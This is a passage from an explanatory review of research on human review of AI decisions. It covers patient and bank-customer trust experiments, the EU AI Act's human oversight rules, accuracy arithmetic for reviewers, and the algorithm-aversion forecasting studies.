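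In some surveys of everyday decisions, people show no general preference for humans. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes one survey in which researchers assigned people either a human or an algorithm to decide about them, then let them switch. People chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, argues that consumers are especially receptive to algorithms that offer a practical advantage over humans. People in such surveys choose who should decide, and someone who prefers an algorithm for the first decision may still want a human to hear an appeal.

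### Why people want a human reviewer

The most obvious reason is that a human might catch the AI's mistakes. In-Mind's overview lists this reason first, and many of Schaffernak and colleagues' participants mentioned some version of it. The second German experiment gives it some support, because trust recovered when the doctor was less exposed to the AI's influence. But the researchers did not measure how many errors people expected the doctor to catch. Several participants also thought the AI could notice things that a doctor had missed.

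People may also believe that a machine will ignore what is unusual about their case. In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed this belief, which researchers call "uniqueness neglect", as an explanation for resistance to medical AI. Schaffernak and colleagues measured it with statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account". On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 2.96 when the doctor used no AI and 3.24 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included participants they had excluded for misremembering the AI's role.

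The second experiment gave firmer results. A suggested diagnosis raised the worry by 0.67 points if the doctor saw it from the start, but by only about 0.18 if the doctor made a judgment first, and the pattern held when all participants were included. The experiments show that the way a doctor uses AI affects how personal the care seems. They do not show that this feeling changes trust, because participants reported both after reading the same story, and a third belief could have caused both. Adding a human also does not always make advice seem more personal, since Reis and colleagues found no increase in perceived empathy from the combined label.

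A third reason concerns influence more than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people who want to challenge an algorithm's decision prefer a human reviewer to another algorithm because they want a better chance of a favourable outcome and think a human is easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and ensured understanding.

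Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study, gave similar reasons. One preferred a human because you can tell a person that you lack some of the required criteria and offer to learn. Others pointed out that humans vary, so someone turned down by one official can try another, whereas an algorithm will probably give the same answer each time.

If this is right, people can want a human reviewer without thinking that humans decide better. An applicant with a weak case gains from a reviewer who is open to persuasion, even if such reviewers make worse decisions overall. The evidence is still indirect, because Lyons and colleagues measured people's desire for control but could not assign it, and people who want control may dislike algorithms for other reasons. A stronger test would vary how open the reviewer is to argument while keeping the reviewer's accuracy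 the same.

In-Mind's overview adds that people may want someone to hold accountable, or someone who can explain the decision. It takes both ideas from *Humans in the loop*, a 2023 law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price. Both are plausible, but the experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Schaffernak and colleagues cannot test the first, because neither varied who would answer for a mistake. A few of the German participants wrote that they would trust the decisions more if the doctor explained the AI to them. Their comments show some demand for explanations, but not that people trust a reviewed decision because they expect an explanation.

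Respect is another reason people give, and researchers have not isolated its effect either. Some participants in the qualitative study felt that leaving humans out of a decision devalues the person it concerns. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, found a related argument that human review upholds human dignity when a decision seriously affects someone's life. It also notes that few submissions considered whether review procedures designed for human errors would work for algorithmic ones.

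### What imagined decisions leave out

Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from people reacting to scenarios. Reis and colleagues' participants judged a single reply to someone else's question. They could not describe their own symptoms or ask a follow-up, so the study left out much of what might make a human doctor valuable. Schaffernak and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as the patient, but the participants were about 25 on average, and many of the visits concerned diseases that mainly affect older people.

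The stories also draw attention to the AI's role, which patients might overlook in a clinic, yet many participants still missed it. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 15% of respondents in their first survey and 22% in their second for wrongly reporting how the doctor had used the AI. Reis and colleagues excluded 9% in their second study for naming the wrong source of the advice. Both teams were right to check, but the reported effects mostly describe people who noticed and remembered the AI's role. Including the excluded participants left the German results largely unchanged.

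In a real consultation, a statement about human review may matter less than other factors. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, another preregistered survey experiment, people found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive made more difference than its source. So a patient might accept wrong advice that seems intuitive and doubt correct advice that doesn't, even if the advice is attributed to a nurse.

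Patients may also know their doctor. Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in new clinics, or had the regular doctor away on leave, so that feelings about real doctors would not affect the answers. This made the comparison cleaner but removed a likely source of trust. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions and seven who work on such systems, and found that trust depended more on the other humans involved than on the system's features. Fourteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that a promise of review could reassure people much more if they trust the doctor.

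Stated trust may not predict what patients do. In the first German experiment, the AI's suggested diagnosis lowered trust but did not significantly change how likely people said they were to follow the doctor's advice. Participants faced no consequences for their answers, whereas a real patient who rejects the advice may have to find another doctor or go untreated.

The German stories also left out whether the doctor and the AI agreed, and participants never learned whether a diagnosis was right. Such experiments cannot show whether a reviewer's presence limits the loss of trust after an error. It might limit the loss if people credit the doctor with catching the mistake, but it might also increase it, because an error that gets past the doctor lowers confidence in both. Testing this requires participants who see the outcome of a decision and could lose something by it, such as bank customers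 investing their own money.

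## Bank customers advised by an AI with or without a banker

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested third-party oversight on people with money at stake. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. Customers in two branches decided which loans to fund, received advice, and then decided again. The advice came from an AI, from a banker who had used the AI, or supposedly from a banker alone. It was never binding, so every customer had a user override.

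The main outcome is reliance, measured by whether each final decision matched the advice. Customers invested money the researchers had given them. They made all their decisions before any payout, so the experiment can show how a banker's involvement affects reliance but not how customers react to an error.

### How the bankers changed the AI's advice

The loans came from a large online lending platform and were old enough for the researchers to know which borrowers had repaid. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million such loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the size of the loan, the interest rate and the borrower's income. It correctly predicted the outcome of about 73% of the loans they had held back for testing. For each loan, the AI gave one of seven risk levels and recommended investing if that had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money.

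In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans using the same seven facts. They chose a risk level and recommended for or against investing, then saw the AI's risk level and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers could not copy it. Two of each banker's recommendations, one made before seeing the AI's assessment and one made after, earned the banker €10 each if correct.

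The bankers moved towards the AI's recommendations but kept some of their own judgement. The share of their recommendations that matched the AI's rose from 58.5% to 70.4%. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The bankers may still have made the recommendations less accurate, because the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

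The researchers picked ten loans and used the bankers' most common final answer for each as the advice, but told customers that it came from one banker who had worked with the AI. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. They disagreed on two, and each was right about one of these.

### What the customers did

Research assistants recruited 137 customers who visited the branches between 4 October and 26 November 2021. The researchers excluded seven who gave the same answer for every loan. Of the remaining 130 customers, 45 received advice from the AI and 42 from a banker with AI. The other 43 received the same advice as the banker-with-AI group, but the researchers told them only about the banker. No group received advice from bankers who had worked without AI.

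For each loan, customers had a separate €100 to keep or invest. If they invested it, they got it back with compound interest if the borrower repaid and lost all of it if the borrower defaulted. The stakes were real but modest, because at least one participant in ten would win a lottery and receive the result of one randomly chosen decision.

Final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often in the banker-with-AI group than in the AI group. The standard error was 4.6 points, so the true effect probably lies between about 6 and 25 points. This contrasts with the Hungarian survey of imagined decisions, in which human involvement did not raise trust in financial investment.

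The estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for customers' age, attitude to risk and initial decisions, among other things. On six of the ten loans, the two groups received different risk levels, different recommendations or both, so Yang and colleagues gave each combination of loan and advice its own baseline in the regression. Because these baselines absorb any difference between the groups on those six loans, the estimate depends almost entirely on the four loans with identical advice. The table shows how often decisions on those four loans matched the recommendation.

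| Source of the advice | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Agreement with the AI did not rise at all after customers saw its advice, whereas agreement with the banker rose by almost 14 points.

The recommendations on these four loans were all correct, so the main result shows only that a banker's involvement made customers more willing to follow good advice. Yang and colleagues warn that it might also make them more willing to follow bad advice.

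They also split the loans by the risk level in the advice. The banker's involvement increased agreement by 21.3 points for the riskier loans (standard error 6.0) and by 9.4 points for the others (standard error 6.2). Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ.

Of the four loans with identical advice, the two riskier ones came with a recommendation not to invest, and the two safer ones with a recommendation to invest. So customers may simply take a warning more seriously when it comes from a banker.

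### Whether the customers earned more

Yang and colleagues calculate that customers in the banker-with-AI group had payoffs about 45% higher than those in the AI group. This figure overstates the gain in euros because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one euro, in which losing €100 counts as 0 and keeping it counts as about 4.6. The estimated effect on this scale was 0.371, which is equivalent to avoiding a default in eight more of every 100 decisions, a gain of about €8 per decision.

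The gain came from the riskier loans. Both riskier loans with identical advice later defaulted, so customers who followed the warning kept their €100.

Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 per decision before the advice to €111 after it, so doing better than the AI group does not mean doing better than without advice. One likely reason for the fall is that the AI and the bankers both advised against a five-year loan at 18.25% interest, which turned €100 into €231.

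### Emotional cue or better advice

In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, the version published in Management Science, Yang and colleagues describe human involvement as "a peripheral cue that enhances the affective appeal of the advice". They disagree with the explanation In-Mind's overview would suggest, that customers may follow the banker because they expect a human to improve the AI's work.

The phrase "peripheral cue" comes from a model of persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1986. People can judge a message by its content and quality, which the model calls the central route. They can also respond to signals such as who is speaking and how that person makes them feel, which is the peripheral route. Yang and colleagues argue that uncertainty pushes people towards the peripheral route, and that a banker makes an uncomfortable decision feel safer.

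The first evidence on whether customers think a banker and an AI complement each other comes from the group that heard only about a banker. The banker-with-AI group followed the advice 5.4 points less often than this group, though the difference was not statistically significant (standard error 3.7 points). If customers thought the two complement each other, they should have followed them together more often than the banker alone.

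These groups had 42 and 43 people, too few for this result to show that customers treated the two sources equally. The true difference could be from about 13 points in favour of the banker alone to about 2 points in favour of the banker with AI. Customers may well have discounted the advice because an AI was involved. But the range leaves little room for the advantage that the banker with AI should have if customers believed the two had complementary skills, so Yang and colleagues have a good case on that narrower question.

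A customer can also expect better advice from a banker without believing that the banker's skills complement the AI's. If she thinks that a banker who knows the local business judges borrowers better than any machine, she will follow the banker more than the AI, whether or not the banker also used an AI. Her decisions would look the same as those of a customer who merely finds bankers comforting.

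Yang and colleagues also point to the larger effect for riskier loans, using risk as a stand-in for uncertainty, though they acknowledge that the two are different. Whether a borrower will repay is most uncertain when the chance of default is 50%, but the researchers put loans at that level in the less risky half. The AI and the bankers gave one of the riskier loans an 80 to 90% chance of default, a fairly confident prediction.

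A more serious problem is that the descriptions of the advisers differed in more than whether a banker was involved. Both groups that knew about the AI read that it had identified 70% of the borrowers who defaulted in a test. The banker-with-AI group also read that the banker could use personal expertise "to provide a more accurate risk assessment", always made the final recommendation, and had no financial incentive to mislead them. The AI group received no comparable assurances. Some customers may have followed the banker's advice because they had read that it was more accurate, so the 15.5 points measure the effect of the banker together with these assurances.

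### The online follow-up

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions could have affected the results, and they ran an online experiment with more closely matched wording. In July and August 2024, they recruited 100 German speakers through Prolific and analysed the answers of 87. Participants considered the same ten loans, but for smaller sums. The researchers told 44 participants that the advice came from an AI and 43 that it came from a banker with access to an AI. Everyone received the same advice on each loan and read that it was correct in about 70% of cases.

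Final decisions matched the advice in 71% of cases with a banker and 65% without one. After adjustment, the difference was 7.1 percentage points, less than half the estimate from the branches.

| Increase in agreement with a banker involved | Bank branches | Online |
|---|---|---|
| All loans | 15.5 points (standard error 4.6) | 7.1 points (3.0) |
| Riskier loans | 21.3 points (6.0) | 8.9 points (4.4) |
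| Less risky loans | 9.4 points (6.2) | 3.7 points (4.6) |

The two overall estimates do not differ significantly, so the smaller online effect may be due to chance. It may also be smaller because the assurances were removed, or because the online adviser was unknown rather than an employee of the customer's own bank. The online result is better evidence for an effect of the banker alone, because the advice and the stated accuracy were the same in both groups.

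Before participants learned who would advise them, they estimated how often each kind of adviser would be right. Their average estimates were 69% for an AI, 65% for a banker and 76% for a banker with an AI. They rated bankers no higher than AI, which counts against the idea that customers followed the banker because they thought bankers were more accurate. But the online participants were about 33 years old on average, compared with 45 for the bank's customers, and people who visit a branch may think more highly of bankers.

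Participants expected a banker to improve on an AI working alone by about 7 points. Yang and colleagues argue that this expectation did not cause the effect, because adjusting for it hardly changed the estimate (7.1 points with the adjustment, 6.6 without). This is weak evidence, because participants stated their expectations before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. Expectations should therefore have been similar in both groups, and adjusting for them could hardly have changed the estimate even if they had caused the effect. A more informative check would test whether the banker had a larger effect on participants who expected more from adding one.

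A better argument is that all participants were told the advice was right 70% of the time. This fell short of the 76% that some had expected from a banker with an AI, but roughly matched the 69% that others had expected from an AI alone. If participants believed the figure and only expected accuracy mattered, the banker should have made no difference.

### Whether the participants felt more comfortable

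After their final decisions, participants rated their trust in the adviser. Some statements concerned trust in the adviser's competence, which Yang and colleagues call cognitive trust, such as whether the adviser was "like a real expert". Others concerned emotional trust, such as whether the participant felt comfortable relying on the adviser.

On average, the banker raised the two ratings by about the same amount, 0.34 points for cognitive trust and 0.31 for emotional trust, and neither increase was statistically significant. The evidence for an effect on emotional trust is that the banker raised it more among participants who had more often been unsure of their initial decisions. Yang and colleagues found no significant pattern like this for cognitive trust.

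That contrast may be due more to the questionnaire than to the participants. Answers to the three statements on cognitive trust were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped one statement. The scale's reliability was 0.41, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Because the measure was so noisy, a clear result for emotional trust and an unclear one for cognitive trust do not show that only emotion mattered.

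Emotional trust also accounts for only a small part of the overall effect. When Yang and colleagues added it to their regression, the banker's effect fell from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Their more detailed model suggests that emotional trust mattered more to uncertain participants, raising agreement by 4.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.6). This does not establish that trust caused agreement, because participants rated their trust after deciding. Having just followed a banker's advice may lead someone to report feeling comfortable with it.

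Comfort and perceived quality are also hard to separate in principle. People usually feel comfortable relying on an adviser they consider competent, so their agreement with "I feel comfortable about relying on the advisor" may partly reflect how competent they think the adviser is.

Sharing responsibility could also have made the decision easier, but only 17% of participants thought the adviser bore any responsibility for it. The share was about 14 points higher with a banker, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample.

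If comfort is the reason, it seems to require more than a familiar name. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment in which investors did not trust market forecasts more, and may have trusted them less, when the researchers replaced "AI" with "ChatGPT".

### When human supervision lowers credibility

Two further experiments suggest that people judge the quality of the review. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), an article in Psychology and Marketing, researchers gave participants the same investment report but attributed it to a human, an AI with hidden workings, an AI with visible workings, or an AI under human supervision.

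The labels had only small effects on how credible participants found the report, and none on how they invested. Participants found the human-supervised AI the least credible. Adding a human to an AI therefore does not always make it more credible, even in finance.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared five beliefs that might explain how a report's apparent source affects its credibility. The most important was perceived oversight adequacy, which they describe as the inference that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". This evidence shares some of the weakness of the evidence for emotional trust, because people who already find a report credible may assume that someone competent checked it.

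Perceived oversight could nevertheless explain why human involvement helped at the bank but not in the experiment with the report. The bank's customers read that the banker had expertise, was free to reject the AI's assessment and always made the final recommendation. The words "human-supervised" convey much less, and may suggest someone who glances at the output and approves it. The same difference in wording may also explain the conflicting results on nursing-care plans and medical advice.

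This explanation also fits the online experiment, in which both groups read that the advice was right 70% of the time. Two advisers with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. If an AI's errors include recommending a loan to someone who obviously can't repay it, a customer has good reason to prefer advice that a banker has checked, even if the banker introduces other errors and overall accuracy stays the same. Yang and colleagues asked participants how accurate they expected the advisers to be, but not what kinds of errors they expected.

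The emotional explanation also remains possible, because a banker from the customers' own bank may comfort them more than a nameless supervisor of an AI would. Researchers could test the two explanations by separating the banker's roles. One group of customers would receive the AI's advice from a friendly banker who says she has not checked it. Another would receive it on a screen, with a note that a banker they will never meet has examined every loan. Customers should follow the friendly banker more if comfort drives the effect, and the advice on the screen more if perceived oversight does.

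## The EU's human oversight rule and whether the trust it creates is deserved

The savings bank could choose whether to involve a banker in its AI's advice, but in a few years many organisations in the European Union will have to involve a person. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring, law enforcement and health care. Any extra trust this creates is deserved only if the overseers do something useful.

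### What the law requires and when

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

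- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

A doctor who oversees a diagnostic system therefore has a user override, while her patients have third-party oversight.

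Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses a system must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In many cases it must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but it does not have to tell them how often the overseer corrects the system.

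Article 14 is linked to trust through the AI Act's broader aim of promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, though the article itself never mentions trust. According to Langer, Baum and Laux's overview of human oversight in In-Mind, the reasoning is that overseers should reduce the risks of AI, which should make people trust it more and organisations more willing to adopt it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce the first of them on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to two later dates:

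| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the oversight requirements for AI in regulated products if other laws protect people at least as well. Nobody can yet measure how Article 14 affects errors or trust, so the evidence comes from other forms of human review.

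### How a reviewer who adds nothing can raise trust

Langer, Baum and Laux imagine two hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatments. AutoMedica uses its plans automatically, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and can change them. If the doctors at BetterTogether approve every plan, patients receive the same treatment at both hospitals but may trust it more at BetterTogether. They may also assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's reasoning even if she understands it no better than they do, or that she can change a plan even if the hospital has not given her the authority. Langer, Baum and Laux call such trust unwarranted.

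Their objection applies only where human involvement raises trust, as it seems to have done among the bank's customers but not in several of the medical experiments. But where human involvement does not raise trust, it also cannot increase uptake in the way the Act's supporters hope.

Trust can also become more accurate for the wrong reason. If patients believe that DocBot is right 70% of the time and it is right 90% of the time, a doctor's signature that raises their estimate to 85% brings it closer to the truth, even if she changed nothing. But her signature might raise their estimate just as much if DocBot were right only 60% of the time. Trust that depends on the signature alone therefore matches the system's quality only by luck.

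### When review makes decisions more accurate

A doctor who approves everything leaves DocBot's accuracy unchanged. A doctor who intervenes may correct errors but also overturn plans that were right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. The accuracy of the final decisions is

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × c

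Accuracy after review is higher than 0.9 only if c is more than nine times f, because the AI produces nine correct outputs for every error. In 1,000 cases it makes 100 errors, and a reviewer who corrects half of them (c = 0.5) adds 50 correct decisions. If she also overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs (f = 0.05), she loses 45, and accuracy rises to 90.5%. At 10%, she loses 90, and accuracy falls to 86%.

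Even a reviewer who corrects most of an AI's errors can lower accuracy overall. Langer, Baum and Laux suppose that DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors 80%. If a doctor always replaced DocBot's diagnosis with her own, and her mistakes were unrelated to DocBot's, she would correct 80% of its errors but also overturn 20% of its correct diagnoses. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%.

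Review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI's accuracy is a, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share f of its correct outputs, review helps only if c is greater than f × a/(1 − a). The table shows what share of correct outputs a reviewer who corrects half the errors can overturn before she adds more errors than she removes.

| Accuracy of the AI | Correct outputs per error | Largest share of correct outputs she can overturn |
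|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21.4% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

### How well real reviewers do

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

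| Combination of human and AI, compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Whichever did better alone, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Humans alone, where they outperformed the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
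| AI alone, where it outperformed humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, their involvement usually made its results worse. The apparent gain in creative tasks, such as producing text or images, could be due to chance, though the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Most of the choices that worry lawmakers, such as whom to hire or arrest, are decision tasks.

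Combining humans with AI clearly helped when the humans were better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same procedure for different tasks. Participants saw a prediction from an AI that was right 73% of the time, then gave their own answer. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

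By the formula, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% on the birds, even if they never overturned a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, where accuracy fell to 69%, they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

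These results are discouraging for human oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI because they expect it to outperform people. But they do not settle what Article 14 will achieve, because they varied widely between experiments and because in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. An overseer who watches a system and intervenes only when something looks wrong might do better or worse.

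Average accuracy also treats all errors as equally serious. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a human may be worth including if she prevents rare but very harmful mistakes. The reviewer who lowers accuracy to 86% by correcting 50 errors and introducing 90 is still worth including if each error she corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces. But this requires evidence that reviewers catch the worst errors, and the participants in Zurich who adjusted test-score estimates were, if anything, less likely to change the worst ones.

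### Reviewers in government

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and 14 emphasise human discretion. The other seven, including the proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the protection that any of these approaches promises.

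His examples include reviewers who intervene too little and others who intervene in the wrong cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial. How many of these decisions were mistakes is hard to tell, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The evidence of bias is more troubling, because judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

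Not every case supports Green's conclusion. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. They overrode many of its errors.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision may intervene too much because they want to contribute something to it and underestimate how accurate the AI is. Article 14 explicitly warns overseers about relying on a system too much, but not about intervening too much. If that warning makes them more suspicious, they could correct more of the system's errors but also overturn more of its correct outputs.

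The same article discusses one remedy, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends uncertain ones to a human. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and flags 200 as uncertain, of which 120 are right and 80 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors and overturns 10% of the correct outputs among those 200 gains 40 correct decisions and loses 12. Accuracy rises to 92.8%, whereas it would fall to 86% if she reviewed all 1,000 cases at the same rates. The example assumes that she does as well on uncertain cases as on others, which may be optimistic, and that the AI's confidence scores identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. She would not see the 20 errors that the AI makes with confidence.

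### Accountability, explanation and appeal

Human oversight may be valuable even if it does not improve accuracy. Langer, Baum and Laux argue that it can make decisions easier to understand and challenge, and people may want someone to answer for mistakes. A patient might reasonably prefer BetterTogether if the doctor there can explain the treatment plan and reconsider it when the patient objects, even if both hospitals make the same number of errors.

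This is a good reason to want a human involved. The patient can trust the hospital to listen to her and explain itself, but she has no reason to think the plan is more likely to be right.

Oversight also has to deliver these benefits in practice. Green argues that it can weaken accountability, because the companies that sell an algorithm and the agencies that use it can blame a junior employee for failing to stop its errors. He is also sceptical of laws that let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Many of those affected do not know about this right or lack the means to use it, and the harm may already be done by the time a reviewer responds.

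Article 14 does little to secure these benefits, since its stated aim is to reduce risks and it does not make the overseer responsible for explaining decisions or hearing appeals. Any right to an explanation or appeal has to come from other provisions. Langer, Baum and Laux call the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" because it focuses on risk reduction, where the evidence for oversight is limited, and neglects oversight's other uses. They want lawmakers and organisations to decide what each overseer is for, then design the job accordingly.

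### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer deserves trust only if she has enough authority, information, time and skill to improve decisions. Articles 14 and 26 give reviewers the formal authority to reject an AI's output, but that authority means little if a reviewer's manager treats every override as a mistake or a delay.

A human overseer needs to know what the system can do and where it tends to fail. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence level or explanations of its output. Evidence that the AI lacks may be more useful, such as a symptom that a doctor notices when examining a patient but that isn't in the records.

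Neither article mentions time for review, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include it. A doctor with a few seconds for each plan can do little more than approve it or guess.

Overseers need to be able to tell the AI's correct outputs from its errors, and general professional experience does not guarantee that skill. The Omnibus weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but it sets no test of whether they improve decisions.

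An organisation could run such a test itself. A hospital could give its doctors past cases with known outcomes and count how many of DocBot's errors they correct and how many of its correct plans they overturn. Green proposes something similar for governments. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish evidence that the planned human oversight works and obtain public approval. Because the agency would be arguing for its own plan, the public would need access to experts who could challenge its evidence.

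## Forecasters who watch an algorithm make mistakes

An agency that publishes how well its reviewers do also shows the public how often its algorithm is wrong. This may put people off the algorithm even if the human alternative is worse. In 2015, before their experiments with overrides, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published *Algorithm Aversion*, the paper that introduced the term. It describes five studies in which people could watch a statistical model make imperfect forecasts before deciding whether to bet on it.

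### The forecasts and the bets

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They were judging real past students, and predicted each one's percentile rank among classmates on a measure of success that combined grades, the respect of fellow students and later career progress. Participants saw eight facts about each student, such as admission test scores and interview quality. A model built on the records of hundreds of earlier students used the same facts. The researchers described it as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

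The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of them practised on 15 students, learning each student's true percentile straight after the forecast:

- The model group saw the model's forecasts and made none themselves.
- The human group made their own forecasts and did not see the model's.
- The model-and-human group made their own forecasts and then saw them next to the model's.
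- The control group skipped the practice.

Everyone then moved on to ten more students, with a bonus of $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten.

The other studies changed parts of this design. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human group and varied how the bonus worked. Studies 3a and 3b asked participants to rank US states by airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, worth $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more people because the researchers had seen weaker results in their own earlier, similar studies. Study 4 returned to the business students but offered a choice between the model and a participant from Study 1.

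| Study | Participants | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students | 361 | Own forecasts | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2: students | 206 | Own forecasts | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a: airline passengers | 410 | Own forecasts | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b: airline passengers | 1,036 | Own forecasts | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
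| 4: students | 354 | Another person's forecasts | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

Participants would have earned more by relying on the model in every study, though the amounts were small. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

### How many people chose the algorithm

*An example data analysis*, by Collins, and *Reproducing the original findings* reanalyze the original data and give exact counts for Studies 1 and 3b.

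| Group | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Human | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Model | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Model-and-human | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Watching the model make forecasts reduced the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Making their own forecasts and seeing how far off they were had no significant effect on participants' choices in either study. The drop may have been smaller in Study 3b because the model's error there was only about half that of the participants, whereas in Study 1 the model was only modestly more accurate than they were.

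The published tests for Studies 3a and 4 imply drops of roughly 13 and 24 points among people who saw both sets of forecasts, compared with people who had not seen the model's. Study 4 matters most for interpreting why people turned away from the model, because its participants had no forecasts of their own at stake and so attachment to their own judgement cannot be the explanation.

Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In Study 1, it outperformed 61 of the 90 people in the model-and-human group during practice. The test statistic that Dietvorst and colleagues report for these 61 people implies that 19 of them (31%) chose the model, compared with 64% of people who had never seen its forecasts. The same calculation for Study 3b gives 103 of 230 (45%), compared with 57%. The difference was also significant in Study 4 but not in Study 3a (p = .11).

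These counts also show that participants cared who had done better. Of the 29 people in Study 1 who saw the model do no better than they had, only two chose it. In Study 3b, three out of 25 did. Luck probably misled many of these people, since 10 or 15 forecasts are too few to rank two forecasters reliably.

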